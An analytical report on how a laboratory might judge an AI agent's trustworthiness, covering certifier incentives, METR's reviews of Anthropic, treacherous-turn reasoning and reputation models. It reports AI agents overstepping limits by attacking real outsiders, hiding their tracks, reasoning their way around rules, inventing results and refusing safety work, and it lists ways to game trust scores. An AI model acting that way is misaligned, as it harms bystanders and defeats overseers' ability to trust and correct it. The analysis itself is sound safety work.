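Hood compares the scheme to credit scoring and invites the existing credit bureaus to take part. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lender usually knows within weeks whether a borrower has missed a payment, and lenders largely agree on what a missed payment is. An agent can qualify for the "verified" tier if its operator proves control of a web domain, but the draft doesn't yet include a procedure for withdrawing that status if the operator loses the domain. The protocol also can't prevent a compromised issuer from signing any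 score for any agent under its authority. Hood suggests comparing several independent issuers and keeping a public log of the scores they issue, which would at least help an investigator find the false ones afterwards.

### When the certifier needs the customer

Certifiers may have little reason to be strict if the firms they certify pay them. Benjamin Edelman studied this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), using seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites from a list of roughly half a million popular ones. To measure trustworthiness, Edelman used SiteAdvisor, whose software downloaded programs from sites and signed up with test email addresses to see whether spyware or spam followed.

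Of the sites on the list with a seal from TRUSTe, a leading certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Sites that visitors have reason to avoid gain much more from a seal than well-known retailers do, so the worst sites have the strongest motive to apply. Strict requirements would keep them out, but TRUSTe's requirements were lenient, and TRUSTe reported revoking only two certifications in ten years.

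The comparison doesn't show that seals made sites behave worse. Certified sites may also have been more likely to ask for an email address, which gives them more opportunity to send spam, but the gap remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites. The result also isn't true of all seals, since sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The laboratory should therefore ask a certifier how many applicants it rejects and how many certificates it has withdrawn.

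Better evidence on incentives comes from an experiment that changed them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants over two years. For those plants:

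- The experimenters assigned auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives caused the false reports, not a shortage of honest or competent auditors.

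Under the old system, a clean audit was weak evidence of compliance. Auditors passed 93% of plants, but only 41% were compliant. Assuming auditors never failed a compliant plant, a plant that passed had a 44% chance of being compliant, barely better than the 41% for a plant picked at random. If the 80% reduction applied equally to particulates, that chance would rise to about 80%.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The design would also be harder to apply to AI than to emissions. Emissions have a legal limit and an instrument that measures them, so a second engineer can find out whether the first one lied. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature for roughly this reason. There are no settled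 methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A central fund could still pay AI auditors, but they could repeat measurements only for narrow claims, such as whether a monitor raises an alert when it should.

### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

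Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. The last claim rests partly on a track record, because the report argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The laboratory has to discount the same kind of inherited track record when its agent changes version, but the consequences of being wrong are far worse here.

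*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in October. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Their only source was the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence correctly.

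The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the report's internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

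Someone who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that doesn't show its successor will be safe. Capabilities are rising fast, so this attestation should count only for a short time, even though it has no expiry date. Readers also can't check the point about monitoring, because the examples behind it are not public.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. A veto can still make favourable reviews weaker evidence, because readers never learn how many unfavourable ones a company has suppressed. This review was critical enough that Anthropic clearly didn't use its veto to block criticism.

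### METR's November assessment of research acceleration

METR had much better access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

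Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can examine one part of the case, a trend in Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the rate. Part of the reasoning for settling on about two is in material that Anthropic redacted, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details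 of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it, so the redacted pages don't contain a proof. This makes the redactions more of a problem, because a second group of experts might have read the same evidence differently. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is believable, but readers can't check it either.

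The company under review also had some control over what METR examined. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question, and it disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check.

Even so, METR's access gave the public details that Anthropic's own report had left out. The public version, from August, described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's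 Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR was also sceptical of numbers that made AI look more useful. In informal polls, the average answer from Anthropic's staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still wait a week for computers.

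### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR isn't really independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks ordinary accounting rules would probably force METR to withdraw.

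Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

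The two critical reviews that METR published after Gyges wrote are decent evidence that social ties don't stop it from saying unwelcome things, but they don't address the point about authority. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace and can still require redactions. An AI company can punish a strict auditor by withdrawing access, much as plants in Gujarat could by hiring a different one, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

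### Illinois and compulsory audits

Illinois will soon make audits mandatory for large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

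Compulsory audits remove the adverse selection that Edelman found, because careful and careless developers alike must have them. For the same reason, knowing that a developer has been audited won't help a laboratory choose between two large developers, so it would have to read what the auditors found. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and under the old system they were nearly worthless, so a laboratory should also find out who selected the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checked a sample of the work.

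Suppose the laboratory is choosing an agent in 2029, and the developer has a favourable audit from 2028. The laboratory could reasonably infer that an outsider examined the developer as an organisation, and that the developer expects another examination within a year. If the auditors looked at how the developer handles incidents, the audit is useful evidence about whether the developer would notice and disclose a fault.

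The laboratory could not infer from the audit that the agent analyses data correctly, because a developer with sound safety practices can still sell a mediocre research agent. It also could not assume that the audit covered the current model, which may be several versions newer than the one the auditors saw. Many agents come from small companies that build a scaffold around a large developer's model. The audit might then cover the large developer but not the company that wrote the instructions, chose the tools and runs the agent.

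### When an attestation adds evidence

An attestation should change the head's mind only to the extent that the issuer would have refused to sign if the claim were false. In terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of signing if the claim is true) / (chance of signing if it is false)

Suppose the head thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer's staff follow up alerts. An auditor like those in Gujarat's old system would sign for every good developer and about 88% of bad ones, so a signature would raise the head's estimate only to 63%. With the reforms, the share of bad developers that get a signature might fall to about 18%, and a signature would then raise the estimate to 89%.

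To keep that share low, an issuer needs evidence that the developer didn't select. METR had such evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the survey was small and provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because the conclusion was supported by its own evaluations and by the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. This gave readers a second reason to believe the conclusion, which they would not have had if METR had only checked the report's argument.

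Several attestations don't help much if they all rely on one source. Five firms that read the same internal report will repeat any mistake in it. Two auditors who each collect their own data provide better evidence, even if both are less distinguished.

An attestation also has to name the version it covers and say what the issuer could not see or publish. METR's disclosures about redactions let readers lower their confidence in the specific claims affected, and a certificate without such disclosures would deserve less trust. The issuer's fee and future access should not depend on a favourable result. Few AI attestations meet this last condition today, because developers still decide who gets access.

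The laboratory could ask the auditor for a better claim about its own agent. The auditor could trigger 20 false alarms on dates the developer doesn't know and count how many the staff investigate within a day, instead of reading five days of logs. If the staff investigate all 20, the 95% upper limit on the share of such alarms they miss is about 14%. This test would cost more than two interviews and a staff list, and the developer might refuse it. The head would learn something from a refusal too, though a developer could have honest reasons for not wanting strangers to set off alarms in its systems.

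## Whether good conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes

The head of the laboratory is considering giving the agent the administrator password for the computing cluster so that it can repair crashed machines at night. The password would also let it delete every dataset the laboratory owns. The agent's 300 graded tasks show how it behaves when it has little power and someone reads its results, but none of them gave it the chance to do that much damage.

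The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the worst version of this problem, which he called the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose aims conflict with those of the people in charge of it. If it misbehaves while it is weak, they will correct it or switch it off, so it cooperates until nobody can stop it. Meanwhile, its developers may have watched AI systems become more reliable for years as they became smarter, and concluded that the next one will be safe too.

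*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) calls a similar difficulty the "King Lear problem". In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters profess their love. Two of them flatter him and turn on him once they have power. An agent that behaves well only while it lacks power would leave the same record as one that always behaves well. Lear also disinherits the third daughter, who loves him but refuses to flatter him, so he rewards only the flatterers. A laboratory that selects agents by one reviewer's grades similarly risks choosing those that are best at pleasing the reviewer.

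### What a clean record can rule out

An agent is "strategic" if it behaves well only until a betrayal would succeed. Bayes' rule applies to an agent's record just as it does to an auditor's signature. The head takes the odds that the agent is strategic and multiplies them by the chance that a strategic agent would have this record, divided by the chance that an honest agent would.

Suppose the head starts with a 10% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9. A strategic agent that never slips is as sure to produce a clean record as an honest one. The ratio of the two chances is then 1, and the suspicion stays at 10% after 300 tasks or 300,000. ("Clean" here means free of any sign of deceit, since honest agents make ordinary errors too.)

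Now suppose a strategic agent slips on 0.5% of tasks, for example by copying a file it has no use for, and someone always notices. It would get through 1,000 tasks without a slip only 0.7% of the time (0.995^1000), so 1,000 clean tasks cut the suspicion to about 0.07%. The result depends heavily on what the head assumes about slips:

| Assumption about a strategic agent | Suspicion after 300 clean tasks | Suspicion after 1,000 clean tasks |
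|---|---|---|
| It never slips | 10% | 10% |
| It slips on 0.5% of tasks, and reviewers notice every slip | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| It slips on 0.5% of tasks, and reviewers notice one slip in ten | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| It is equally likely to be the kind that never slips or the kind that slips on 0.5% of tasks, with every slip noticed | 6.4% | 5.3% |

In the last row, the record has almost ruled out the clumsy kind of strategic agent but gives the head no evidence about the perfect kind, so more clean work would hardly lower the 5.3%.

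Agents of late 2026 are far from able to hide all their misconduct. Some have written in their reasoning that they were inflating a score, and others have reported experiments they never ran, in papers submitted with logs that showed this. But a bad agent can also have a clean record without scheming, because its routine work rarely tempts it. If one task in 1,000 is tempting and a bad agent gives in 60% of the time, it slips on 0.06% of tasks. Even if reviewers notice every slip, 1,000 clean tasks lower the probability that an agent is bad only from 10% to 5.7%. The incidents of 2026 look more like occasional lapses under temptation than the patient scheming Bostrom described, though that could change as models become better at planning.

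### Two years of useful work

People have carried out something close to a treacherous turn. XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged its overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many of the machines that installed it.

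Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new release.

In January 2024, Jia Tan's record consisted of more than two years of mostly useful work, which was how Jia Tan had gained the power to publish releases. Freund had no reason to doubt the contributor and uncovered the betrayal by measuring the software.

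The XZ Utils case doesn't show that track records are worthless, since it is only one case and a great many volunteers with equally long records never betray anyone. But whoever was behind the name had to do years of skilled work to get one chance at an attack. An AI agent could build up as much useful history in a few weeks, with much less effort.

### When future income deters betrayal

Economists have a more optimistic argument, in which good conduct lasts because it pays. Suppose an operator earns $1,000 a month from its agent's good name, and values each month's income at 95% of the income from the month before. This 95% is its discount factor. The income it expects from next month onwards is worth

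1,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 1,000 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = $19,000

An operator that cares only about money will pass up any betrayal worth less than $19,000, as long as customers would find out and never hire it again. If it can come back under a new name and regain its full income after six months, it loses only those six months:

1,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ $5,000

Both figures assume that customers discover every betrayal. If they discover only half, the deterrent halves to about $9,500, or $2,500 for an operator that takes a new name. This matters for research because a false result is much harder to notice than missing money. The deterrent also shrinks as the relationship nears its end. An operator that plans to leave the business after three more months of income has at most $2,700 to lose, and in its final month it has nothing to lose.

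By this argument, even an operator that would betray the laboratory on a large job would behave well on small ones. If stealing the laboratory's data were worth $100,000, the agent's reputation would have to earn about $5,300 a month to deter the theft, or about $20,000 a month if the operator could rebuild that reputation under a new name in six months.

### How reputation can increase temptation

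*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows that as the stakes rise, an agent's temptation to steal can grow faster than the deterrent of losing future income. In its model, an agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence is behind them), which together determine how much business customers entrust to it. Each period the agent either earns a fee on that business or steals a larger share of it and starts again with a damaged reputation. A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it can steal.

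The result is simplest when reputation changes very slowly and the agent doesn't have to put up a deposit. Temptation then rises with reputation if

*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*)

where *θ* is the share of the business the agent can steal, *f* is its fee as a share of the business, and *β* is its discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of collecting the fee forever. In the paper's standard example, *θ* is 70% and *f* is 6%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 60%, so temptation grows with reputation. With 0.95 it is 120%, so temptation shrinks.

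To put this in dollars, suppose the agent can handle at most $100,000 of business a month. Starting again costs it $5,000, and it then gets $1,000 of business a month. The proportions are from the paper and the dollar amounts are invented:

| Monthly business | Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of betraying and starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.9 | $12,000 | $9,540 |
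| $80,000 | 0.9 | $48,000 | $51,540 |
| $20,000 | 0.95 | $24,000 | $10,140 |
| $80,000 | 0.95 | $96,000 | $52,140 |

The more patient agent stays honest at both sizes. The less patient one is honest at $20,000 a month but betrays its customers once its business passes about $45,000. A customer studying its record at $20,000 would see no sign of this, because only the agent's opportunities change as its business grows, not its character.

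A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can solve the problem in this example. If the agent must deposit an amount equal to 10% of the business it handles, and tying up that money costs it 3% of the deposit each month, even the less patient agent stays honest up to the $100,000 maximum. But Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits make honest work less profitable, so an honest agent puts less effort into quality.

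After a betrayal, an agent may have to start again with nothing, or it may keep its identity and take a bad rating. For an agent with a good reputation, keeping the identity is usually the milder punishment, because much of the reputation survives. Under the beta formula, for example, an agent with 100 good ratings and one betrayal still scores 98%. A reputation system therefore shouldn't count a betrayal as just one more failed task. This isn't an argument for letting agents change names easily, since a permanent name with a severe penalty attached would deter them more than either punishment.

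The model assumes that every betrayal damages the agent's reputation, which is too optimistic for research. Nobody has yet tested the model in real markets for agents.

### Whether the incentive reaches the model

These calculations assume someone who wants money and plans ahead. An operator fits that description, but the model doesn't earn the fee or lose the deposit. The prospect of losing customers, like a low rating, can affect the model only through its instructions or training. Gatta and colleagues mostly treat the agent and its controller as a single decision-maker, so their results apply much better to an operator's decision to cheat than to a model that misbehaves against its operator's wishes.

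A model with long-term aims of its own might care about its record, but that wouldn't reassure the head, because a good record earns more autonomy, which is what the AI in Bostrom's scenario is waiting for. Frequent replacement might push such a model to act early, while it is still easy to stop, unless it expected its successor to share its aims.

An operator with strong reasons to prevent misconduct can still fail to prevent it, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, did in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of how well agents could break into a simulated network. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos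 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This resembled the XZ Utils attack but took days instead of years. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. So a model can consider whitewashing even when it has no income to protect.

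Mythos 5 was trying to finish the task. It didn't wait for power, and the testers could read its plans in its reasoning, so this was not a treacherous turn. UK AISI says that the task was hard, that a set-up error sometimes made it look impossible within the rules, and that nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even with the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

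### What models say and what they do

During the incident, Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as simulated. This could have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

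With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section prohibiting attacks, it continued in 3 of 25.

Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. However, when the researchers instead asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their behavior was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

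Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It frequently cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may encourage it, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data.

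An interview is therefore weak evidence of how the laboratory's agent will behave. If the head of the laboratory asked the agent whether it would ever delete a colleague's data to free up disk space, it would probably say no. It might still delete the data at three in the morning, after ten failed attempts to restart a machine.

The evidence comes entirely from cybersecurity exercises in which the agent's job was to attack something, so it may not apply to ordinary research. But similar gaps have appeared elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 rationalized and took part in price-fixing in a business simulation, having earlier called the practice unethical.

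### Conduct in apparent tests and in the real world

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic had first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs.

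In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is a concern for reviewers who rely on an agent's own reports.

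The other models' behaviour varied. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that the attack was not allowed. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but that may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found no other incident as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million. Yet in a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Severe incidents were rare mainly because the situation rarely arose, not because the model handled it well. A laboratory that looked only at the overall rate would have learned almost nothing about how Mythos 5 behaves when it can't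 solve a task within the rules.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
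| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted the attack in 500 runs, which by the rule of three would put its attempt rate below about 0.6%. But it usually held back because the attack looked difficult rather than wrong. The next two OpenAI models in the table, which were more capable, attempted it in 7% and 32% of runs. So a clean record that reflects a lack of ability is a poor guide to what a stronger model will do, or what the same model will do with better tools, such as an administrator password.

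The zero for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. Their lower attack rates could reflect better values or better detection of tests. The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in these challenges, but took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's copy of its own incident. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in that case was true.

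In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little reassurance, because models sometimes hold that belief during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed it in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

Models look better in tests that more closely resemble research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two models often refused to help with safety-related work. Open refusals are inconvenient, but the laboratory can see them and reassign the work. The study predates the models in the summer's incidents, and a strategic agent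 waiting for a better opportunity would also have passed.

### What a record can still reveal

Most misconduct a laboratory is likely to meet is not strategic. An agent that invents results, ignores spending limits or hides failed runs will usually do so on small jobs too, and a well-checked record will show it. A bad record is more informative than a good one. Suppose honest agents produce something that looks like a cover-up on 0.1% of tasks, and strategic ones do so on 0.5%. If the head of the laboratory initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is strategic, a single such case raises that to about 36%. The head can refuse the password on that basis without knowing whether the agent was scheming or careless.

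Perfect concealment is also hard to maintain over many tasks. If 300 laboratories use the same agent for a combined 30,000 tasks a month, a strategic agent that slips only once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of slipping at least once in the first month. This assumes that slips are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Someone also has to notice the slip and tell the other laboratories.

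An agent that is waiting for a chance to misbehave must also recognise when the chance is real. The models in the 2026 incidents were bad at this and mistook real systems for simulated ones. As long as models can't reliably tell the difference, a strategic agent can't safely misbehave whenever a large opportunity appears, because the opportunity might be staged. This protection weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

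Capability tests face Bostrom's objection as well, since an agent that behaves well only until it has power would pass them. They also miss situations that nobody thought to stage. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the misconduct later seen in its incidents, because the company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Tests became much more useful once people knew what to look for. UK AISI tried its new scenarios on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A track record could not have shown this in time, because the model didn't have one yet.

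Looking inside the model could in principle distinguish the two kinds of agent even though they behave alike. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during its incident and found weak signs that the model was sometimes less confident that it was in a simulation than it claimed. This evidence is too weak to justify giving an agent an administrator password, but internal activity is the only source of evidence mentioned here that doesn't depend on the agent having already misbehaved.

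## Rules for raising and lowering autonomy

The head of the laboratory has test results, 300 graded tasks and an auditor's statement, but still has to decide which work to have reviewed. The rough rule so far has been to skip review when the chance of a serious error, times the hours it would waste, is less than the hours a review takes. That works if reviewers catch every serious error. If they miss some, the calculation must also include the share they catch.

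### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability of a serious error, *L* the loss if nobody notices it, *R* the cost of a review, and *d* the share of errors that a review catches. Without review, the expected loss per task is *pL*. With review, the laboratory pays *R* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* to the errors the reviewer misses. Skipping review is cheaper when

*pL* < *R* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

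which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* < *R*

Suppose the agent made 2 of its 15 serious errors in 200 routine reruns of standard experiments, and the other 13 in 100 more varied tasks. A review costs $40 and catches 70% of errors, and an unnoticed error in a routine task costs $2,000. The laboratory should skip review of routine tasks if their error rate is below 40 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 2.9%.

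Under a beta-binomial model with a uniform prior, the agent's estimated error rate on routine tasks is 3/202, or 1.5%, so the head should skip review. But the 95% upper bound is about 3.1%, so a head who wants to be nearly certain should keep reviewing.

The stakes of this choice are fairly low. If the error rate is 1.5%, skipping review saves about $19 per task, and if it is 3.1%, skipping loses about $3.50. About 20 more tasks without an error would bring the upper bound below the threshold. When losses are small and frequent, they average out, so the head can reasonably use the 1.5% rate. For the varied tasks, the estimated error rate is about 14% and each $40 review prevents about $190 in losses, so review should continue.

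Caution matters much more when an unnoticed error would cost $200,000. The threshold falls to 0.029%, and by the rule of three the agent would need about 10,500 clean tasks to bring the upper bound below it, which would take almost nine years at 100 tasks a month. Even a head who used the average estimate would need to see about 3,500 clean tasks.

The first calculation counts *d* twice if the 2 recorded errors are only the ones that reviewers caught, because the recorded rate is then already *p* × *d*. In that case, the head should compare the recorded rate with *R*/*L*, which is 2%. The estimate of 1.5% is still below that, but the chance that the true figure is above the threshold rises from about 7% to 23%, and the expected saving falls to about $10 per task.

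### How much people catch

The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and one large experiment found a far lower rate for a quicker kind of review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the prompts. Only 13.6% of testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

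The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making the case for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. And spending an hour on a research report is very different from glancing at a prompt. Still, if the laboratory's $40 review caught only 13.6% of errors, the threshold would rise to 14.7%. The head would then skip review for an agent that fails on one task in seven, because the review would catch so few of its errors. Those errors would still cost the laboratory almost $300 per task. The rule only compares reviewing with not reviewing, so the head also has to decide whether the agent should do the task at all.

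People seem to pay more attention to plans than to commands. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a command and 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. Part of the difference must be because most commands are harmless, but the gap still suggests that an hour of review may do more good before an experiment than after it.

People can also approve a plan because they defer to the agent that proposed it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis a dataset and an AI coding agent. At four points where two methods were defensible, a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The specialists chose that method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

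The trial shows that a researcher may sign a plan without much independent judgement, though not that the specialists would have accepted a wrong method, since none of these choices was an error. The laboratory could have the researcher write down a preferred method before reading the agent's.

### Progressive Trust and its five measures

Sato's Progressive Trust draft, from September 2026, concerns an agent's conduct. Software outside the agent applies access rules to each action and keeps a log that the agent can't alter. Five scores from 0 to 1 come from that log. Each has an obvious way to raise it without doing better work:

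| Measure | What raises the score | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | High stated confidence in actions that the access rules then permit | Take many harmless actions with high confidence |
| Judgement | Asking a person about decisions that turn out to need one | Propose something a person is sure to stop, and ask first |
| Effectiveness | Ending sessions with the declared goal achieved | Declare easy goals, and make sessions longer so that they count for more |
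| Precision | Rarely undoing its own actions | Leave mistakes in place |
| Adaptability | Succeeding with a revised request after a refusal | Trigger refusals that are easy to fix |

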